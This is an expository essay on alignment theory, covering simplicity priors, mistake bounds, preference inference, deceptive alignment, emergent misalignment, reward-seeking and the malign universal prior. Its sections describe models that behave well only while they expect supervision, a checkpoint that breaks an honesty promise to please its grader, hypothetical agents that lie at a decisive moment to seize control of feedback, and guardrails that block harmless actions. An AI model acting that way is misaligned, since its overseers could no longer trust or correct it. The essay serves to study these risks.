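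The truthful hypothesis could also be the longer one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raise this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which is about AI systems that know more than their overseers. Such a system has to translate its own concepts into human ones to report what it knows, and the translation may get longer as its understanding diverges from ours. It needs only a model of a person to predict what that person would say. The prior and the rater's errors would then both favour the wrong hypothesis.

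### What a simpler rival costs

Now suppose that the feedback is accurate and the intended behaviour fits all of it, but a rival has a description d bits shorter. The rival starts with 2^d times the target's weight. With β = 0, one mistake in which the learner followed the rival eliminates it, whether d is 1 or 1,000. With a larger β, n such mistakes reduce the ratio to 2^d β^n, which reaches 1 when

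n = d / log₂(1/β).

The right β depends on how reliable the labels are. A Bayesian learner that expects a fraction ε of labels to be wrong multiplies a hypothesis's relative weight by β = ε/(1 − ε) each time the hypothesis disagrees with a label.

| Expected share of wrong labels | β | Disagreements that cancel a 10-bit lead | Disagreements that cancel a 100-bit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
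| 2% | 1/49 | 2 | 18 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 4 | 32 |
| 33% | 1/2 | 10 | 100 |
| 47% | 0.9 | 66 | 658 |

The formula does not include the target's length. If the intended behaviour takes a million bits to describe and its only serious rival takes 100 bits fewer, 100 disagreements are enough at β = 1/2. A target with a long description needs many corrections only if it has much simpler rivals, or many rivals that each need their own correction.

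Only wrong labels on disputed cases increase the number of those cases the learner needs. If a share q of these labels is wrong, and the learner updates its weights after every label, it needs on average 1/(1 − 2q) times as many disputed cases. That is a quarter more for q = 0.1 and five times as many for q = 0.4. Once q reaches one half, no number of disputed cases is enough. A rater can be right 99 per cent of the time overall and still be wrong on most of the cases that distinguish the target from its rival. In the citation example, a second rater who opened the articles and corrected a third of the disputed labels would leave q at two thirds, which is still above one half.

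When disputed cases are rare, it takes more feedback to collect enough of them. If they never occur in training, the odds between the intended behaviour and this rival stay at 2^d to 1 in the rival's favour, however much feedback the learner receives. With a 10-bit difference, they are still 1,024 to 1 after a billion correct answers. This doesn't violate any mistake bound, because a learner that follows the rival never disagrees with the feedback. The extreme case of such a rival is a hypothesis that errs only at a chosen moment.

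### Preferences and irrationality

Some hypotheses would still fit the feedback equally well even if people checked every possible case. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an AI that tries to work out what a person wants by watching what the person does. Someone may set an alarm every night and sleep through it every morning because they want to get up and are bad at it, or because they want to stay in bed and enjoy ignoring alarms, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

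In their model, a policy π specifies what the person does in every situation, and the AI knows it perfectly. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's reasoning, skill and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The AI has to find the right pair.

Without further assumptions, an AI can't infer a person's reward function from their policy, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. One can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the value an agent loses by not following the best policy. It implies that whatever the AI does, its regret will be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that it can't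 rule out.

A preference for simple explanations often rescues learning from results of this kind, but here it fails. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three degenerate pairs, all compatible with the policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Always 0 | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wants exactly what they do, and never errs |
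| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Hates everything they do, and always does it |

Each of the three degenerate pairs is at most a small constant, c, longer than the shortest compatible pair. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A few lines of code are enough to turn that program into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the reward function in the second row only has to run π and check whether the action matches.

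If a compact set of desires and biases generates all the behaviour, the true pair is short, but so is the shortest program for π. A degenerate pair can contain the true planner and reward function as a subroutine. If the extra code takes 200 bits, the true pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate one.

Another compatible pair has exactly the opposite preferences. It replaces R with −R, and its planner is the original one modified to reverse the sign of any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the description length changes by a few bits. An AI that adopted this pair would try to bring about whatever the person least wants.

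These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that in some artificial language the program for the true pair could be the single digit 0.

They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would give it less weight. Part of their evidence is the amount of detail the true pair must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person's planner has to include the size of every such bias. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Choosing one account of a person's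 biases therefore adds information that their behaviour does not contain.

### What would separate the pairs

This problem doesn't affect an AI that only has to predict or imitate people, because all the compatible pairs predict the same actions. Solomonoff's predictor would learn to predict those actions within about K(π) mistakes. The choice of pair matters when the AI has to do better than the people it learned from, or act in situations where they have never acted. Mindermann and Armstrong give these as reasons for inferring a reward function.

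They propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to err. People evidently have such beliefs, since they regularly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Even the very weak assumption that people tend to pursue what they want, and not its opposite, is enough to reject the pair with reversed preferences. The pairs are so close in length that a few bits of the right information would decide between them, but that information can't come from the behaviour.

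The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better actions more often and err at random. It rules out the reversed pair but leads the AI to mistake systematic biases for preferences. If someone sleeps through the alarm every day, the AI infers that the person likes to sleep in. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an intermediate method that starts from noisy rationality and then adapts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

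Asking the person doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because speaking is also an action, and each degenerate pair fits it as well as it fits any other action. If the person says "I wish I had got up" and the AI takes that as evidence about the reward function, it is treating the statement as a sincere report. That is itself a normative assumption, though a reasonable one in most cases.

A pretrained language model's training data includes many statements of this kind. On a universal machine with such a model built in, the true pair might be about as short as the degenerate pairs, which would undermine the conjecture. The proof would still hold on that machine, so the degenerate pairs would remain close to the minimum length. Pretraining can make the right account of human preferences easy to specify, but developers still need a way to make the AI choose it over the degenerate pairs.

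### Simplicity arguments about an AI's own goals

A similar tie can arise between the goals an AI system might have. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all behave well in training. The first has the intended goals built into it. The second has a pointer to whatever its developers want. The third, the deceptively aligned model, has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well because its developers would otherwise change it. Almost any long-term goal would give it that motive, so its goal can be very simple. The other two need a full description of the intended goals or an accurate pointer to them. There are also many possible unrelated goals, and their prior weights add up. Hubinger notes that a bias towards fast computation would count against the deceptive model, because it has to keep working out that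 good behaviour serves its goal.

Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and concludes that the simplicity advantage is probably small. He argues that an advanced model will already have concepts for what its developers want and for many other things, so it can point to any of them with few bits. He still puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained by ordinary methods.

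A small advantage is harmless if the feedback covers cases where the goals lead to different behaviour. With β = 1/2, ten such cases cancel a 10-bit advantage. A deceptive model avoids producing such cases, so the advantage would persist. But a 10-bit difference is smaller than we could expect to estimate, since a change of programming language or a penalty for the extra reasoning that deception requires could reverse it.

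In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack the part of the argument that relies on counting. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. For the networks with seven binary inputs, 2^64 functions fit the training data, and only one of them is right on all the other inputs. Yet the networks with a strong simplicity bias made few errors on simple targets.

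Hubinger replied that one should count programs or parameter settings rather than functions, which amounts to counting by weight. Weighted counting can favour either side. Suppose there are 2^20 unintended goals (about a million), each with a description 30 bits longer than the intended goal's. Together they have about a thousandth of its weight. If their descriptions are only 10 bits longer, they have about a thousand times its weight. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that we can't conclude anything from the number of bad goals alone, but their objection does not show that the total weight of those goals is small, and nobody has measured it.

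Another candidate is the goal of getting a high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers the argument that this goal is simple and leads directly to good performance in training, without the extra step of reasoning about self-preservation that a deceptive model needs. It extends the argument to related goals, such as maximising the reward for a single action rather than over a whole training episode, and says there is no particular reason to expect one of these over the others. Their prior weights would also add up, as long as the goals lead to the same behaviour.

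### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to observe which of two rules a real model learns when both fit the training data equally well. If all the training examples are bad medical advice, the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" both fit. The narrower rule needs an extra condition, so it should take more bits to specify.

Models usually learn the broader rule. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why, first in the post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* and then in a 2026 conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They trained models to give bad medical advice and still answer other questions normally, but only by penalising any change in the models' behaviour on other subjects. The penalty serves as feedback on the cases where the two rules differ, and with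 it the models learned the narrow rule.

They then compared the two solutions and found the general one "measurably more stable and more efficient". It achieved a lower loss for a change of a given size to the model, and small random disturbances harmed it less. So the model could represent both solutions, but training found the general one more easily. Experts surveyed in advance had failed to anticipate emergent misalignment.

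A reader of the post asked why a model that is bad at everything should get a lower loss on medical questions than one that is bad only at medicine. Simplicity alone wouldn't explain that. The reply was that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. If it fails on one example in 200, and then gives the expected bad answer a probability of one in a million, these failures add 0.07 nats to its average loss. So in practice the general rule was simpler and also fitted the training data slightly better.

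The general solution seems hard to avoid by adjusting the training procedure alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run with both better behaviour on other subjects and a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activations before the narrow training predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. We would expect this if the prior determines the model's behaviour in cases the feedback doesn't cover.

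The same tendency can help developers. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains. A bias towards general solutions therefore makes a few corrections, good or bad, affect behaviour beyond the cases they cover. This bias is a problem for a developer who wants an exception, because the exception takes extra bits to specify.

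### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward-seeker is a model that does whatever the grader rewards. Wherever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what they want.

This is different from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something unintended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. It is seeking reward without hacking. It behaves as intended for as long as it expects competent supervision, so there are no mistakes to correct.

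*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of artificial documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then tends to write what its grader supposedly likes, the model follows the grader over the users. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for each.

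They then tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average over 14 coding tests. Choices between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

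| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubles the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplies the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In both conditions the documents say that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, so the late checkpoint usually went against its developers' stated wishes. But it was more honest than the early checkpoint when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved it.

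Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results may not apply to all models. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and models with safety training could behave differently. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though Meinke thinks current models tend to converge on it.

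The usual remedy for a rival rule is to add training cases on which it differs from the intended one. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader will score well on the new cases too. The reward-seeker and the intended model differ only where the grader departs from the developers' intentions, and there the reward-seeker scores higher. As with the rater who never opens citations, corrections help only if the grader gets better at judging the cases where the two differ.

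### Varied training

A reward-seeker needs a model of its grader, which many tasks do not require. For a single task, it may be simpler to learn a trick that works. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking wins out over such tricks. In the model, every environment (a type of training task) has its own local skill, and reward-seeking competes with all of them. Practice in one environment also improves performance in similar ones. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the local skills, it wins once there are enough different environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

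A comment on the post suggests that a general strategy should also have an advantage because it is simpler than many separate skills. Suppose describing a local trick takes 30 bits per environment, while describing reward-seeking takes 1,000 bits once, plus 5 bits per environment to work out what the grader rewards. With ten environments, the tricks take 300 bits and reward-seeking takes 1,050. The totals are equal at 40 environments, and at 1,000 environments the tricks take five times as many bits.

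The toy model makes strong assumptions, for example that learning a local skill does not improve reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests it on several training methods and models. With such measurements, researchers can compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

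Reward-seeking and doing what the developers intend both work across environments, so by the toy model's reasoning, varied training should favour both over a collection of local tricks. It favours reward-seeking over the intended behaviour only if the grader makes errors that a reward-seeker can exploit, or if reward-seeking is easier to learn or more common at the start.

Traits can also spread without earning any reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In this setting, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between whether an answer has the trait and how much more common that answer becomes. Suppose a reward that ignores tone makes half of a model's answers 20 per cent more likely and the other half 20 per cent less likely. If a confident tone appears in 60 per cent of the rewarded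 answers and 40 per cent of the others, its overall frequency rises from 50 to 52 per cent in one step.

A behaviour's starting frequency matters more in reinforcement learning than a prior weight does in a weighted vote. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. In each batch, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows in proportion to π × Ā. Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how far their average reward exceeds the group's average. A related equation predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. The researchers could also predict whether a given reward function would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, using only measurements made before training.

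Because π appears in the formula, a rare behaviour grows slowly even when it earns a high reward. If its advantage stays about the same, the number of batches it needs to become common is roughly proportional to 1/π at the start. A behaviour that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes about 100 times as long as one that starts in one in 100. With Bayesian updating, it would take only about twice as long, because the time grows with the logarithm of 1/π. Both relationships apply to intended behaviour as much as to reward-seeking.

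Under the formula, the more common of two behaviours with the same reward also gains more in every batch, whereas a Bayesian learner leaves the odds between two equally successful hypotheses unchanged. Suppose that reward-seeking appears in 10 per cent of attempts and the intended strategy in 5 per cent, that both always succeed, and that everything else fails. If all three follow the formula, then by the time failures have fallen to about 4 per cent of attempts, reward-seeking has risen to 88 per cent and the intended strategy only to 8. If the starting shares were swapped, the intended strategy would reach 88 per cent instead. When the grader rewards two strategies equally, developers therefore have most influence before reinforcement learning begins, while they can still change which of the two is more common.

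## Errors that come late or cannot be undone

A rival rule that fits all the feedback so far may differ from the intended behaviour only on a case that comes up years later. A mistake on that case counts towards the mistake bound, but the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not when the last one happens or how much damage each one does.

### No date for the last mistake

Some sequences with short descriptions contain a single surprise that comes later than anyone could calculate in advance. For example, let T(k) be the longest running time of any program of at most k bits that eventually halts, and take the sequence of T(k) zeros followed by endless ones.

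1. The description is short. Some program p of at most k bits runs for exactly T(k) steps. To generate the sequence, run p, print a 0 for each step it takes, and print 1s once it halts. These instructions add a fixed number of bits, c, to p. The sequence therefore has a complexity of at most k + c, and Solomonoff's predictor makes at most k + c errors on it.
2. For large k, one of these errors comes at the switch. As in Chernov and colleagues' sequence of zeros and ones, the mixture gives a 1 after n zeros a probability of only about 2^(−K(n)). The number T(k) takes nearly k bits to describe. Anyone who had it could run every program of up to k bits for T(k) steps, collect the outputs of those that halt, and print the first string not among them. That string needs more than k bits, so T(k) can't have a description much shorter than k bits. The predictor is therefore nearly certain of another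 0 when the first 1 arrives.
3. T(k) eventually exceeds every computable function g(k). Take a program that contains the number k, works out g(k), counts up to it and halts. Writing k down takes only about 2 log₂ k bits, so for large k the whole program is shorter than k bits. T(k) is at least as long as this program runs, which is more than g(k) steps. (The extra c bits make no difference, because g(k + c) is computable too.)

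So no computable function of the description length gives a round after which the predictor makes no more errors.

Even a machine with a short description can run for an enormous number of steps before it halts. A two-symbol Turing machine with five states takes about 45 bits to describe, and the longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the description still takes fewer than 60 bits, but at least one machine halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

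### What a clean record certifies

Correct answers don't reduce the number of mistakes that a bound still allows. If the bound is 1,000 and the learner has answered a million questions without a mistake, it could still make 1,000 mistakes.

A clean record is informative only with further assumptions. If the cases are independent draws from a fixed source and the system doesn't change, a million correct answers in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about three in a million. This fails if the inputs change, or if the system can distinguish tests from real use. Alternatively, if the number of rounds is fixed in advance at a billion and at most 1,000 are mistakes, a round picked at random has at most a one in a million chance of being a mistake, but the rounds people care about most are not picked at random.

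The late switch doesn't show that late errors are common. Its prior weight is about 2^(−60) on a machine where it takes 60 bits to describe, which is negligible for most purposes. But more zeros do not lower its odds relative to "zeros for ever", and the same is true of any rival that fits all the feedback so far.

### The low-stakes condition

A misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one mistake in the bound. If no single mistake does more than ρ of damage, 1,000 mistakes do at most 1,000ρ. That limit is $1,000 if each mistake can cost up to a dollar, and $10 trillion if each can cost up to $10 billion.

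In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano defines the setting in which a bound on total error is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people.

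Formally, let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the most that one output can change U_t, and let d be the number of rounds before feedback can influence decisions. The goal is for the system's total utility over T rounds to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρd√T.

A regret bound can provide this because it limits the sum of the differences in U_t between the aligned and the actual output in each round, and that sum equals the total shortfall. The two are equal because U_t assumes aligned behaviour from the next round on, so its value after the actual output in round t equals the value of giving the aligned output in round t + 1.

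If T is a million and d is 100, the limit is 100,000ρ, leaving out the constant. If one output can destroy at most a billionth of everything at stake, the total loss is at most a ten-thousandth. If one output can destroy a thousandth, the limit is 100 times everything at stake, so it guarantees nothing.

A logarithmic mistake bound would give a limit of ρd log₂(1/w). The factor d comes from splitting the rounds into d interleaved streams, each with its own learner, so that feedback on a round always arrives before the next round in the same stream.

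Christiano concedes that the proof for gradient descent needs convex losses, which neural networks do not have, but he expects a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find. Poor optimisation would limit aligned and unaligned models alike, and anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find.

Low stakes remove the danger of a single disastrous decision, but a system can still be unsafe if people give it bad feedback. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do great harm there if people didn't understand the steps, because they would then approve the wrong ones.

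### When one mistake can be final

Without the low-stakes condition, a system can have a low average error rate and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a system makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and each mistake has an independent one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

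Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses. The learner never observes these chances and can only ask a mentor what to do. It should become nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole period while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner must either keep asking its mentor questions at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the learner can make both the total added risk and the rate of questions approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

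Both results assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner therefore follows an ordinary learning algorithm in situations close to those the mentor has already dealt with, and asks the mentor in all others. The assumption excludes cases like the late switch, where two rounds that look alike need opposite answers.

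### Hypotheses with aims of their own

In 2016 Christiano argued that a late error might also be deliberate. In his argument, much of the universal prior's weight belongs to programs that contain agents, and these agents would predict well until an error served their aims. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the steps:

1. The prior penalises the length of a program but not its running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws.
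2. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes and come to control much of them.
3. The inhabitants may work out that their universe is simple enough to have a large weight in somebody's universal prior. They can then guess which parts of it a program would read out as predictions, and control those parts.
4. To gain weight, they simulate the people who use the prior and predict their data correctly. When an important decision depends on a prediction, they give a false one.

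Xu illustrates the danger with a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call the command that runs ordinary Python code, which bypasses any security features of the new language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our data might work by simulating another universe and its inhabitants.

Such a program needs to be short only relative to others that predict equally well. Even the honest hypothesis must specify our universe and pick out one sensor in it. Xu guesses that a universe with intelligent life takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify, while the data behind an important decision would amount to at least a megabyte.

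The inhabitants can also specialise, because they care only about users whose version of the prior favours their universe, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. This saves them 30 to 40 bits relative to a hypothesis that has to specify those users and decisions.

Cohen argues that rivals which misbehave at a chosen moment need extra bits to encode the switch, and this objection applies here too. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe, and that the plan to deceive comes from agents who evolve there.

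Another objection is that the agents cannot know how anyone reads their universe. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* considers a simple machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could take three forms. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and nothing inside the simulated world is evidence about which one holds. Christiano answers that the agents can ignore most of these possibilities because they produce nonsense, and can influence many of the others at once, for example by writing a message in star-sized clumps of matter. The honest hypothesis also needs an unlikely output rule that happens to record a particular camera on Earth.

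A prior that penalises running time might reduce the problem, since evolving a civilisation takes a very long time. Xu thinks such a prior might not remove the problem, because a fast program could still contain fast agents. In a review posted with Xu's essay, a reader argues that the danger could arise well beyond Solomonoff's predictor, in any system that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough about other possible universes.

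### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument. Wyeth thought that if the universal prior gives substantial weight to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and the agents' influence is not an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) no longer finds this objection convincing.

Solomonoff's predictor may assign more probability than people would to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation. People already know that they are part of the world they reason about, but the predictor's prior does not assume that it is running on a computer. Under that prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from an intelligent being's instruments. If a civilisation simulates only decision-makers, the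 hypothesis that the data come from its simulation needs almost none of those bits.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulating universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have much computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who want different things.

Interventions should also become rarer over time, though slowly. Wyeth expects them at moments with short descriptions, and at most 2^30 moments (about a billion) can have descriptions of 30 bits or fewer. Those moments make up at most about 0.1 per cent of the first trillion rounds. The late switch shows, however, that an intervention may come astronomically late. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and is unsure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

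In the comments, one reader defends a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total log loss exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the pool by at most that predictor's description length, which the reader takes as a reason to expect sane behaviour. A second reader objects that a program with aims of its own can choose when to err, and so can have an excellent average and stay well within the bound. This reader would perhaps pay $400 for an explanation of how the bound rules out such programs. The first reader points again to the sum over all data points, and the second replies that they don't dispute the sum.

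### What the bound excludes

Both readers are right that the bound prevents repeated deception. Suppose the honest hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−1000) and is never wrong. The mixture's total log loss is then at most 1,000 bits. Each time the mixture gives a falsehood a probability of 99.9 per cent, it loses about 10 bits, so this can happen at most 100 times. At a probability of 50 per cent, it can happen at most 1,000 times. These limits apply to all the dishonest hypotheses together, however their predictions are coordinated.

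The bound allows a single confident falsehood at the worst possible moment. A hypothesis whose agents lie loses its weight when the truth comes out, but by then those agents may have what they wanted. If the falsehood persuades people to hand over control of the feedback, they may also be unable to correct the error later.

The bound also covers only predictions that feedback can check. Suppose the predictor falsely warns that a harmless action would end in disaster, so people never take the action. Nothing then contradicts the warning, and the predictor could issue any number of such warnings without a recorded mistake.

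The user's protection from the first falsehood comes from the honest hypothesis's weight relative to the dishonest ones, which stays the same while they all make the same predictions. Dishonest hypotheses that together have a thousandth of the honest one's weight can raise the probability of a falsehood to at most about 0.1 per cent. If they have a thousand times its weight, they determine the prediction whenever they agree on one. The dispute over the malign prior is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. The answer depends on the universal machine, and for a neural network it would depend on the biases of training.

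### Letting any plausible hypothesis veto an action

A weighted vote can overrule the one hypothesis that correctly predicts a disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. To be safe, the committee should discount members whose theories are implausible, then follow the member who predicts the most harm.

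The method picks the theory with the highest product of current weight and predicted probability of harm. If the data are independent draws from one source, then from some round N on, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory's estimate. The theorem does not give a value for N.

Bengio and colleagues propose a rule, for data of any kind, that blocks an action if any theory in a leading group rates it too risky. The group is chosen as in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator, with a smaller value of the parameter α letting in more theories. If w is the true theory's prior weight and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of any proposed action never exceeds the group's highest estimate in any round.

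The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, and if the true theory generates the data, its expected value never rises. A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a one per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. So with at least 99 per cent probability, the true theory's weight stays above w/100 for ever, and an α below w/100 keeps the theory in the group.

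This protection is far more demanding than you would expect from a mistake bound. In the table, δ is one per cent, and the last column gives the number of theories that could have a veto at once if their current weights were equal.

| Prior weight of the true theory | Most mistakes for a weighted vote | α must be below | Theories that could have a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 10 | 10^(−5) | 100,000 |
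| 2^(−20) | 20 | 10^(−8) | 100 million |
| 2^(−100) | 100 | 8 × 10^(−33) | 10^32 |

The number of possible vetoes grows with 1/w, while the mistake bound grows with its logarithm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions. The reward for each action depends on a hidden list of ten binary values, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk was too high. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. A large α usually led to an underestimate of the risk for actions whose true risk was 50 per cent. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

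The level of acceptable risk matters too. If every action has a ten per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 rounds is 93 per cent.

A veto can help when feedback alone can't distinguish between two theories. For example, a theory about whether harm occurs and a theory about whether somebody records it make the same predictions until the recording fails, so the data before then favour neither. If α is small enough, both probably stay in the group. If tampering with the records is also harmful under the theory about real harm, that theory can veto the first attempt to tamper.

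But unfounded vetoes are hard to remove. Some simple theories will treat harmless actions as dangerous however much data has arrived, and blocking an action prevents the observation that could refute them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), describes a pessimistic agent with a mentor. The agent performs at least as well as the mentor and, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never causes an unprecedented event of a given complexity. Nobody has to define which events are bad. However, the agent is practical only for very simple sets of models.

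More recently, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examined how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They propose training a predictor to match the Bayesian posterior, the weights that hypotheses should have in light of the data. Training would never reward the predictor for the consequences of its predictions, and a guardrail would withhold answers predicted to cause harm.

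A theorem by Bengio and colleagues limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were 10^(−12) and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. They argue that both numbers should be small but have not measured them. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. This argument is weakest for harm that a single modest error could cause.

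The theorem also measures danger relative to the posterior. If a hypothesis with hidden agents had most of the posterior weight, a predictor that copied its falsehoods would be accurate by this standard. The argument therefore requires the posterior itself to reflect the relevant hazards. Bengio and colleagues treat whether it does as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.
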